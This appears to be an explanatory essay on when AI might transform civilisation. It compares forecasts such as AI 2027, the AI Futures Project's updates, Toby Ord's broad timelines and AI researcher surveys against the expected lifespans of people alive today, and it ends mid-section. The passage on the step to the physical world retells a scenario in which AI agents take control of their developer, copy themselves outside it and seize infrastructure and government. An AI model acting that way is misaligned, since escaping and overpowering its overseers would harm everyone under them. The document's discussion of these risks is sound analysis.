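# Will AI Upend Civilisation Within the Lifetimes of People Now Alive?

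## What is being predicted, and whose lifetimes count

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people do with their minds, such as translating a letter, writing a program or finding a proof. The best-known systems today are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and carry out long jobs on a computer with little supervision. Some forecasters expect AI to change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or to lead to catastrophe, within the lifetimes of many people now alive. Others expect slower change, and some doubt that anyone can usefully forecast this.

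Part of the disagreement arises because people define the terms differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the forecasts for the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked it. The review found that people who disagree about dates are often predicting different events. It also found that even when people share a definition, have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data, they can reach very different conclusions. Clear terms will therefore not settle the matter, but without them it is hard to tell which disagreements are real.

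### What would count as disruption

Civilisational disruption is a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution in how societies work, who holds power or whether people survive. The term covers good changes as well as bad ones, so very different futures would qualify.

Suppose AI learns to do most office work for less than the cost of a salary, and employers switch quickly. Most adults live on wages, their own or somebody else's, and governments tax those wages, so household incomes and public revenue would both fall. This would count as upending civilisation if governments also fell, or if the owners of the AI systems ended up with powers that voters and workers used to have. Job losses alone would not be enough, since economies have lost whole trades before and carried on.

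The upheaval could also start in laboratories. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. The last hundred years brought antibiotics, nuclear weapons, spaceflight and the internet. If that much progress took only a decade, a parliament that sits for five years would have to deal with fifty years' worth of it. Much of it might be very good, and MacAskill and Moorhouse mention longer healthy lives and material abundance. They also expect new weapons of mass destruction and a series of hard-to-reverse decisions with little time to think them through.

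The remaining example is loss of human control. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe "AI takeover" as the risk that an advanced AI is both misaligned (pursuing aims people did not intend) and able to overpower humanity. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes a broader condition, in which something other than present-day humans mostly decides what happens in the world. Misaligned AI could bring that about, but so could digital people, minds that run as software.

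Mass unemployment requires AI to be used in offices everywhere. A century's worth of progress in a decade might require it only where research is done, and an AI takeover might require only a single system that nobody outside its developer has used.

### A working system, wide use, a changed society

For this reason Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasts tend to treat as one. A capability exists once some AI system has it, probably inside the company that built it. It is in wide use once people rely on it in ordinary products and work. Society begins to transform once the capability affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states at a significant scale.

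Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist and economists usually forecast its effects, so their predictions can seem to conflict when both are right. The RAND review gives the example of a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as good as people at most desk work) and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". If a laboratory has such a system in 2030, the researcher is right, even if legal, regulatory or strategic reasons keep the system inside the company. Customers then have to gain access, test it, connect it to their records, decide who answers for its mistakes and reorganise their work around it. If that takes fifteen years, the economist is also right. The two might still disagree about how long the gap will be, which neither has addressed.

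Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first working version to wide use across an economy. People disagree about how fast this will happen with AI. Factories took decades to get much out of electricity, but software spreads over existing networks, and Sarma and colleagues add that a capable enough AI might help to deploy itself.

The stages need not come in order, either. A system that can design a pathogen or break into a power grid is dangerous as soon as it works, even if few people use it. Watching diffusion can give some warning of job losses, but anyone worried about loss of control has to watch the first stage, which outsiders see least.

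### The milestones

AGI has no agreed definition. The working definition is AI that matches or beats people at most work that doesn't require a body, but there are others. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, compares nine prominent ones. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, refers in its charter to "most economically valuable work", which leaves open what counts as valuable and how much is "most".

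The survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much more exact test for AGI. (Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts.) A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A system that met this standard in every occupation except accountancy would fail. So would one that its developer did not make commercially available, which means this definition of AGI already includes part of the second stage.

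Surveys of AI researchers tend to ask about high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues note that an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same term for a far lower bar, machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Surveys also ask about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could fully take over every occupation. Researchers expect this decades later than high-level machine intelligence, although the two definitions sound nearly the same. Sarma and colleagues treat full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, though its definition covers only what machines could do.

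Other milestones compare AI with the best people. A superhuman AI researcher is one that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and adapting to new situations. A company might well have a superhuman AI researcher before any AI outdoes the best judges, negotiators and diagnosticians.

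The order matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes better AI, which then does that research faster. AI already helps with this work, but Sarma and colleagues are concerned with the threshold at which AI does all or nearly all of it.

Transformative AI is defined by its effect on society rather than by what the machine can do. The effect must be as large as that of the agricultural or industrial revolution, a standard that Sarma and colleagues trace to an essay Karnofsky wrote in 2016. Forecasters often quantify this standard, for example as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. Someone could therefore, without contradiction, expect AGI soon and transformative AI much later or never.

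An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take a skilled person. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, its time horizon is two hours, even if it needs only five minutes for each. The same model's time horizon will be shorter at an 80% success rate, so a figure quoted without its success rate means little.

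### How large a change

A date also leaves out the size of what happens. Nate Silver, the statistician and writer, proposed a Technological Richter Scale in his book *On the Edge*, and the blogger thezvi, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, quotes his definitions at length. As with earthquakes, each level stands for ten times the force of the one below and turns up about a tenth as often. Level 1 is a half-formed thought in the shower. Post-it notes only just make level 6, and the video recorder is near the top of it. The levels that matter for AI are these:

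| Level | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | A leading invention of its decade, with a measurable effect on everyday life | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century, disruptive throughout society | Electricity, cars, the internet |
| 9 | One of the handful of inventions that changed the course of history | Fire, agriculture, the printing press |
| 10 | The start of a new epoch for humanity and the planet | AI taking over humanity's dominant position |

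Civilisational disruption begins at about level 9. If AI turned out to be only as important as the internet, it would be a level 8, which is very important but still below the threshold.

Silver's scale has no unit, and the ratings are matters of judgement. thezvi objects to rating the blockchain a 7 when the microwave oven is a 6, and a poll he ran went heavily against the blockchain. Nuclear weapons get a 9 largely for what they could do, while most other entries are rated on their effects so far. A high rating can describe a good outcome as well as a bad one. thezvi agrees with Silver that a level 10 would be either very good or very bad, and thinks very bad is more likely.

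### Reading a forecast of dates

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated AI milestone will arrive. A single year is a poor forecast, and probabilities for several dates are more useful. In 2021, Karnofsky gave his own view as a probability of arrival by each of three years, with the remainder for "not this century".

An invented example shows why the form of a forecast matters. A forecaster sees ten equally likely futures, in which a milestone arrives in 2029, 2030, 2030, 2032, 2035, 2039, 2046, 2058, 2075 and 2110. The most likely single year is 2030, which appears twice, but its chance is only one in five. The median, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is an even chance the milestone will have arrived, is 2037, midway between the fifth and sixth dates. The mean is 2048.

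The mean, the median and the most likely year differ because the possible dates are skewed. Nothing can arrive before today, but it can arrive very late, and late dates raise the mean. If the date in the last future moved from 2110 to 2500, the mean would rise to 2087, while the median and the most likely year would stay the same. If the date became "never", the mean would be undefined. This is a good reason to prefer medians. The skew also means that a forecaster whose most likely year is 2030 has not been proved wrong if nothing has happened by the start of 2031.

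Forecast dates can mislead in two more ways. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it is that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then in which year, if that happens. Answers to the second question leave out every future in which AGI comes later or not at all. In the invented example, dropping the future that ends in 2110 moves the median from 2037 to 2035, and the shift would be much larger for a forecaster with serious doubts. The second problem arises with group forecasts, where the median is the middle answer. Half the group expects an earlier date, and the median doesn't show how much earlier.

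The most useful figure for a question about lifetimes is the chance that the event happens by a given year. The imaginary forecaster puts that chance at 70% by 2050 and 90% by 2075. To apply those percentages to people now alive, we also need to know how many of them will still be alive in those years.

### How long people now alive will live

About 8.3 billion people are alive, and their median age is about 31, according to Chamie (2026), in *Population Age Structures of Countries*. By the count in Pew Research Center's *5 facts about how the world’s population is expected to change by 2100*, 3.3 billion people, or 40%, are under 25, and 857 million, or 10%, are 65 or older. Pew's figures rest on the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), the standard source for such numbers, and so do the life tables that the website GeoRank reproduces for 2026:

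| Age in 2026 | Average years left | Average age at death | Falls in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.8 | 73.8 | 2100 |
| 30 | 48.0 | 78.0 | 2074 |
| 70 | 14.5 | 84.5 | 2041 |

Newspapers quote life expectancy at birth, the figure in the top row, but it understates how long adults can expect to live. Subtracting 70 from 73.8 would give a 70-year-old fewer than four more years, when the true average is more than fourteen. The average at birth includes everyone who dies in infancy, childhood or middle age, and a 70-year-old has already survived those years. Surviving the first year alone raises the expected age at death from 73.8 to 75.7. The gap is much larger where many children die. In Nigeria, life expectancy at birth is 55.0 years, but Nigerians who have reached 30 can expect to live to about 67.

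Another reason to treat these numbers as low is that they are "period" figures, which Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* (2025) defines as the years an average person would live if the chances of dying at each age stayed as they were in one particular year. Death rates have mostly fallen for decades. Visic's *Life Expectancy by Country, 2026* reports that the UN expects world life expectancy at birth to reach 77.0 years in 2050 and 81.7 in 2100. These projections don't include any extension of life through AI.

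The table gives rough estimates of how many of today's 8.3 billion people will still be alive. They combine GeoRank's survival odds with Pew's age groups, assuming people are spread evenly within each group. The last column allows for falling death rates and is even rougher.

| Year | Still alive at 2026 death rates | If death rates keep falling |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | About three in four (6.3 billion) | About four in five |
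| 2075 | A little over two in five (3.7 billion) | About half |
| 2100 | About one in eight (1 billion) | Perhaps one in six |

Pew's projections offer a check on the bottom row. The UN expects 2.4 billion people to be aged 65 or over in 2100. Everybody now alive who reaches that year will be at least 73, so they will all be in that group. At most 29% of people now alive can therefore reach 2100, and the real share must be well below that because the group will also include many people not yet born.

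"Within the lifetimes of people now alive" can mean different deadlines. If one survivor is enough, the period runs well past 2110, since nearly a fifth of newborns will reach 90 even at today's death rates. If most people now alive must still be living, the period ends in the first half of the 2070s. For a typical 70-year-old, it ends in about 2041.

Africans will make up a larger share of the survivors in 2075 than they do of the people alive today, because they are so much younger, even though their lives are shorter on average. Chamie counts about 50 countries and territories with a median age of 21 or less, most of them in Africa, and a similar number with a median age of 42 or more, mainly in Europe and East Asia.

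## The view that it will come within a few years

People with the shortest forecasts expect AI to outdo the best human experts within about four years, possibly within one. On that timescale, even most 70-year-olds should live to see the outcome.

Their argument depends on recursive self-improvement inside the AI companies, where staff already use AI to do AI research. Once AI can do all of that work, they expect systems that can do any office job to follow within months, even if the rest of the economy adopts AI slowly.

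The best-known version of this view is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story that describes period by period how an invented company, OpenBrain, might automate its own research. OpenBrain goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) during 2027. *AI 2027* has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", and predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger effect over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and his group, the AI Futures Project, has since built a mathematical model and now publishes regular forecasts.

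### From coding to everything else

The group's first milestone is the automated coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Coding comes first because researchers have to program most ideas to test them. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese press report, one researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to need a day or two just to get an experiment running. With AI doing the programming, that researcher tries more ideas, and some colleagues give the AI ten at once.

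Unlike an automated coder, a superhuman AI researcher would not need somebody to tell it what is worth trying. It would have what the forecasters call research taste, the judgement to pick a promising direction, design an experiment and decide whether a failure was due to a bad idea or a bad test. The number of working researchers would then depend on how many copies the company's computers could run.

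Top-expert-dominating AI should then follow quickly, because the company can set its automated researchers to work on whatever its models still do badly. The exact speed is less clear. A better training method helps only after somebody has trained a model with it, and the AI Futures Project did not account for that delay until August 2026. Accounting for it made the fastest outcomes less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also worried about bottlenecks that no one has thought of, so in a quarter of his simulations he allowed at least six months between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI.

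The last step, from office work to the physical world, gets the least detail. Eli Lifland, another of the group's forecasters, expects AI to speed up the design and manufacture of chips and then the wider economy, which would feed back into AI. A takeover might not need factories. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, retells a scenario from the safety researcher Paul Christiano in which a swarm of AI agents gains control of the company that built it and copies itself outside the company. Billions of copies take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet, and then the government.

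This step also depends on politics and institutions, which the forecasters have a weaker record of predicting. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo and found that its technical predictions mostly held up, but those about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly did not.

### Why AI research might be automated early

AI research looks like a hard job to automate, so people who hold this view need to explain why it would be automated before accountancy or nursing. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, gives one explanation. Earlier in 2026 he would have guessed that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 was plausible.

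Progress in mathematics did the most to change Patel's mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 an AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence of AI asking deep questions or opening new fields, but Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem anyway.

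He then argues that AI research suits these systems better than mathematics does. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the ideas it brings, so a long list of settled conjectures would not satisfy them. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a new training recipe produces a better model, so trying thousands of recipes would be very valuable even if nobody learned any theory from it.

His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, since other researchers had already recognised that its main ingredient was useful. If he is right, many untried combinations of known ideas may remain, and a tireless system that has read every neighbouring field is well placed to find them.

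One weakness of the comparison is that a computer can check a formal proof with little computing power, while a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and testing it at full size takes a great deal of computing power.

Patel (2026) thinks AI can reach the top of AI research while it is still a poor office worker, and that the research will then fix its other weaknesses. He does not claim that current models can do most office jobs. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* includes his reply to a reader who uses AI at work every day and saw nothing like what the essay described. Patel replied that he had argued for a year and a half that the models' poor ability to learn makes them less productive, and that it is wrong to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

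### The forecasts of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so anyone who expects governments or companies to do so should expect later dates.

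The main new evidence came from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and had spent about three months looking into Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. When they used their model to reproduce the *AI 2027* story, OpenBrain reached that pace in about April 2027, which put real progress five months ahead of the story on this measure.

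Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast requires much more than staff working 1.7 times as fast. As an invented example, suppose half of past progress came from larger computers and half from better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast.

The group then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. In the simplest, it calculated when AI would match the research taste, or judgement, of the best human researchers if progress continued at its recent, faster rate. Assuming a constant rate is cautious, since AI would probably go on speeding up the research.

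Another method uses labour uplift, which is how many times more productive staff say AI makes them. The forecasters assume uplift will keep growing exponentially until it reaches the level they would expect from a superhuman AI researcher. They say the resulting forecast could be too early if staff overstate how much AI helps them, or too late if growth is faster than exponential.

A third method starts from a published graph in which Anthropic sorts its research and development tasks by how far AI has automated them. The forecasters extend the trend until AI does the work by itself. They again leave out any extra speed the automation would bring.

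They also related uplift to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many test results into one score. Each extra point seems to raise uplift by more than the one before, and they extended that trend too. The result depends on whether they trust the staff's own reports or assume that AI gave no meaningful help a year ago. A small model by the researcher Tom Davidson gave another estimate, which holds only if better software can keep the acceleration going without more chips.

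The most elaborate method, the filtered model, starts with the AI Futures Model, which simulates many possible futures with different values for the uncertain quantities. The forecasters left the model unchanged but kept only the simulations in which AI's contribution matched the 1.7 figure for November 2026. They then looked at when those simulations produced a superhuman AI researcher. In the middle case, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026.

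| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 |
| Research taste, at a constant rate | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift for each point on the index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's model | Some time in 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

The February date moves later if the simulations must also match an estimate that AI's contribution was 1.2 in May 2026. This is because most of the simulations that reached 1.7 in November had been climbing faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

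### How the same forecasters changed their dates

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger version of the automated coder, was 2030. The model he used gave December 2028, but he added time to allow for mistakes he could not identify.

The forecast dates moved later during 2025. By the turn of the year, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029, nearly three years later than in the story. The press treated this as a retreat. In January, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) objected in *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* that they had never been confident about 2027. But the later dates did reflect a change in their views, since they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was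 already helping researchers when the story began. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace, and they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

The trend reversed in April 2026, when Kokotajlo brought his median forecast for an automated coder forward to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Lifland moved his forecast forward by a similar amount. They said they were responding to evidence from the previous three months.

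In August the forecasters moved their dates only slightly earlier, but they changed how they reached them. Until then they had relied on METR's time horizons, though nobody knew how long a time horizon an automated coder would need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two measures, the uplift AI gives programmers and the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the capabilities index. Kokotajlo was struck that all three measures gave him nearly the same date. New data had also raised the estimate of real progress from 65% to about 75% of the story's pace, so he moved his date another month earlier.

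Halstead was less sure. His model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he cut to 60% to allow for what the model might have left out. Even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, put the chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029 at no more than 50%.

The METR report and the forecast for 2027 came less than three months later. The group deserves credit for publishing its changes and for moving its dates in both directions. But Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder moved by more than a year between January and April, and the November change was larger than the group had thought at all likely. The current dates could be wrong by at least that much.

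### Christiano and Mowshowitz

Paul Christiano reached a similar view from outside the project. He heads the Alignment Research Center, used to lead safety work at the US AI Safety Institute and before that at OpenAI, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview that Patel (2026) published on 16 November, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe a 1/3" if development does not slow. He thought the chance of an AI takeover in the same year was nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed without precautions.

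These are high numbers from somebody in his position, though they mean he thinks superintelligence within the year is less likely than not. Constantin (2026) makes clear in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he was speaking as a private citizen. She also reports that he had been moved by METR's findings and by hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month. His main short-term worry is the automation of AI development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano calling it urgent to find out whether AI able to overthrow the government is three, six or twelve months away, which he does not claim to know. He wants companies to stop improving their training methods until they can protect them from theft.

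The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz broadly agrees but is less confident. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slowed development and there was still nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027, which he considers only a serious possibility. He also thinks most of them should have changed their minds months earlier, because METR largely confirmed what the companies had been telling everyone.

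The camps are closer than the argument can make them seem. At the end of November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher whose median estimate for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put the chance at about 20%. Both thought that either probability was high enough to make a plan necessary.

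### Objections to these forecasts

The six methods mostly point to 2027, but their agreement is weaker support than it looks because they are not independent. At least four of them depend on figures from Anthropic, either through METR's report or through what Anthropic has published about its own staff. If that company is unusual, or its staff overrate their tools, those methods will all give dates that are too early. The research-taste method is also a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, so agreement between those two adds little evidence. The agreement that impressed Kokotajlo in August has a similar weakness, because he chose the inputs for all three measures himself. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they admit that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

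The model's own record is another reason for caution. A blogger called titotal attacked the first version in June 2025, and in their *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* the forecasters conceded a few mistakes but rejected most of the criticism. November 2026 was a harder test for the current version. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more that month. The filtered forecast therefore rests on a small set of simulations that the forecasters had considered improbable. Those simulations may have had the right values, or the model may have the wrong structure, in which case filtering will not help much. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation but reached no firm conclusion.

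Small changes in the growth rate also move the dates a long way. The simple version of the August method illustrates this with only three numbers. Kokotajlo supposed that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a 20-fold speed-up. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

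If the doubling time is three and a half months, the figure Lifland and colleagues derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, the date becomes November 2027. The starting point matters as much. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 in April, which would bring the date forward to September 2027 even with the slower doubling. A METR study found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR itself thought too low, and starting from 1.2 gives May 2029. Estimates that the forecasters themselves discuss therefore give dates up to twenty months apart for the first milestone alone. Mowshowitz makes the same point about exponential trends in general, and concludes that a good plan must work whether or not the crucial events happen in 2027.

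Finally, outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most useful for its main conclusions, saying it could help other developers go faster. The public version includes the curve behind the 1.9 figure but far less support for the claim that AI caused 80% of the extra speed. METR presented that claim as a guess, and the 1.7 figure depends on it. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) adds that Anthropic is about to sell shares to the public and benefits from appearing to accelerate, though he still thinks a crude form of self-improvement has begun.

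METR did see the material, and it has no stock to sell. But it would not have been surprised by a true speed-up between 1.3 and 3. At 1.3, with the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be about 1.24, only slightly more than the 1.2 the forecasters entered for May.

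## The view that it will come within decades, at a date nobody can fix

Many people who follow AI closely expect it to transform the world within a few decades but think nobody can yet say which decade. They think 2027 is possible and would not be surprised by 2035 or 2050 either. Weak evidence for 2027 is not a reason to expect the change as late as 2100.

Career advisers at 80,000 Hours reached a similar position in *Shrinking AGI timelines* after comparing five groups of forecasters. They found that every group had moved its forecasts earlier in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable.

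### Ord's case for a wide spread of dates

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has made the fullest case for this view. In an interview on 2 July (Wiblin 2026), he gave 2038 as his median date for the arrival of transformative AI. He could not rule out that it would arrive within nine months, or that a company had already built it in secret, though he thought neither likely. He also wants people to prepare for the possibility that it will arrive after 2040.

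Ord defines transformative AI as systems capable of taking over the world, at a time when science and technology are advancing twice as fast as before. An AI that outperformed people at many tasks would not meet this definition if the company that built it had only enough computing power to run a few copies. He chose this threshold because he regards it as the deadline for making AI safe and for most other plans to influence the outcome.

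Ord had set out his reasoning in March in *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by Forethought. His 80% interval for the arrival of transformative AI ran from 3 to 100 years, leaving a one-in-ten chance that it would come before about 2029 and the same chance that it would come after about 2126. He put the chance of it arriving within five years at about one in five.

Ord argues partly from the fact that well-informed people from several fields have studied the evidence and still differ by decades. Anyone confident of a narrow range must believe that equally well-informed colleagues are very probably wrong. Ord sees no good grounds for that, because in such disagreements the colleague turns out to be right about half the time.

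He also points out that the best-known forecasters are themselves unsure. In March, Kokotajlo's published forecast had 2028 as the most likely year for AI as good as the top human experts, but with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord converted this into American presidential terms: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for any later term. A minister who heard only "four years" would probably take it to mean three to five.

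Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found the same mixture in a large set of expert forecasts about AI. Roughly half of the total variation came from each expert's own uncertainty, and the rest came from disagreement between experts. So even if the experts all agreed, much of the spread would remain.

Ord's other reasons concern the technology. He told Wiblin that nobody knows whether very advanced AI requires only many small adjustments to current designs or rare new ideas. AI might find the adjustments by trial and error, he said, but it has not yet shown that it can produce ideas of that kind. If small adjustments are enough, progress could be explosive, though he doubts that it will be. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a page about the same interview, lists 14 common mistakes, including the assumptions that the inputs to AI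 will keep growing at the same rate and that all its capabilities will arrive together.

Ord expects a further delay between intelligence and competence. He suggests that an AI that became superintelligent inside a data centre would resemble the most brilliant graduate ever to apply for a job. It could start in journalism, finance or politics and rise quickly, but nobody would put it in charge of Apple on its first day. Some experience, such as living through a business cycle, takes time that running more copies of the AI can't shorten. Ord thinks this could add between six months and 20 years, depending on the job. The delay matters less for AI research or a takeover, where an AI might need little experience of ordinary workplaces.

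The date of AGI's arrival may be hard to fix even afterwards. In the Forethought essay, Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can tell when they are below or above it, but not exactly when they entered it. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that the best existing systems already counted as AGI. Ord would set a higher standard, but he agrees that whether they count is now debatable.

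Ord's argument from disagreement weakens when new evidence favours one side. His essay and interview both came before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic. Someone who accepts all his reasoning should still have moved some probability towards early dates since then, though they could keep the long tail of late ones.

Ord also worries that people will misuse his conclusion. A minister who hears "we don't know" may feel free to pick whichever date is most convenient. Ord compares the minister to a mayor whose experts disagree about whether a nearby volcano will erupt within a year or in ten years or more. The mayor needs an evacuation plan for an early eruption and earthworks to divert the lava from a late one.

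### What AI researchers have answered

Surveys of researchers show a similar spread, and they go back far enough to show how opinion has changed. At the field's fiftieth-anniversary conference in 2006, the organisers asked how soon machines might be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never".

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report that result alongside their own survey of 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people and 170 replied. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

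The mean answer for the 50% chance was 2081, four decades after the median, because a few people gave very late years, and the form accepted any year up to 5000. Müller and Bostrom also excluded "never" answers, which made up 4% of responses for the 50% chance and 16.5% for the 90% chance. Including them would make the median for the 90% chance later than 2075.

AI Impacts, a research group in California, has since run larger surveys with two much harder milestones. High-level machine intelligence, in the stricter sense, covers every task, and full automation of labour covers every occupation. For both, AI Impacts tells respondents to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anybody would adopt them.

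*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first round, in which the researchers contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and received 352 replies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the later rounds. By 2023 the researchers had widened the invitation to people who had published in six conferences and journals.

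| Year of survey | People taking part | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence | Even odds of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then another 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, little more than a year later. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey also invited researchers from more conferences, but that does not explain the jump, since those from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as the newcomers. Respondents in 2023 also gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037.

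These dates come from an average of many forecasts and are not the answers of a typical researcher. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each set of three, averaged the curves and took the year when the average reached 50%. If one researcher saw a 90% chance by 2050 and another saw 10%, their average would be 50% in 2050, although neither thinks the chance by then is 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

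At least some of the predicted dates were far too late. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, and it took three. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, also report that people most often named jobs in computing and mathematics as the last existing jobs AI would automate.

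But some of researchers' earlier forecasts came to look too early rather than too late. By the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, the expected dates had moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016, even as the expected date for AI being able to do every task moved closer.

Nobody has published a newer survey on this scale. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, posted in October 2025, mentions a fourth round carried out in 2024, with results "coming soon". In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 round as the latest large survey. The most quoted figure for what AI researchers believe, 2047, is therefore three years old.

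### How the wording moves the date

In the 2023 results, full automation of labour comes 69 years after high-level machine intelligence, which is very odd. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left.

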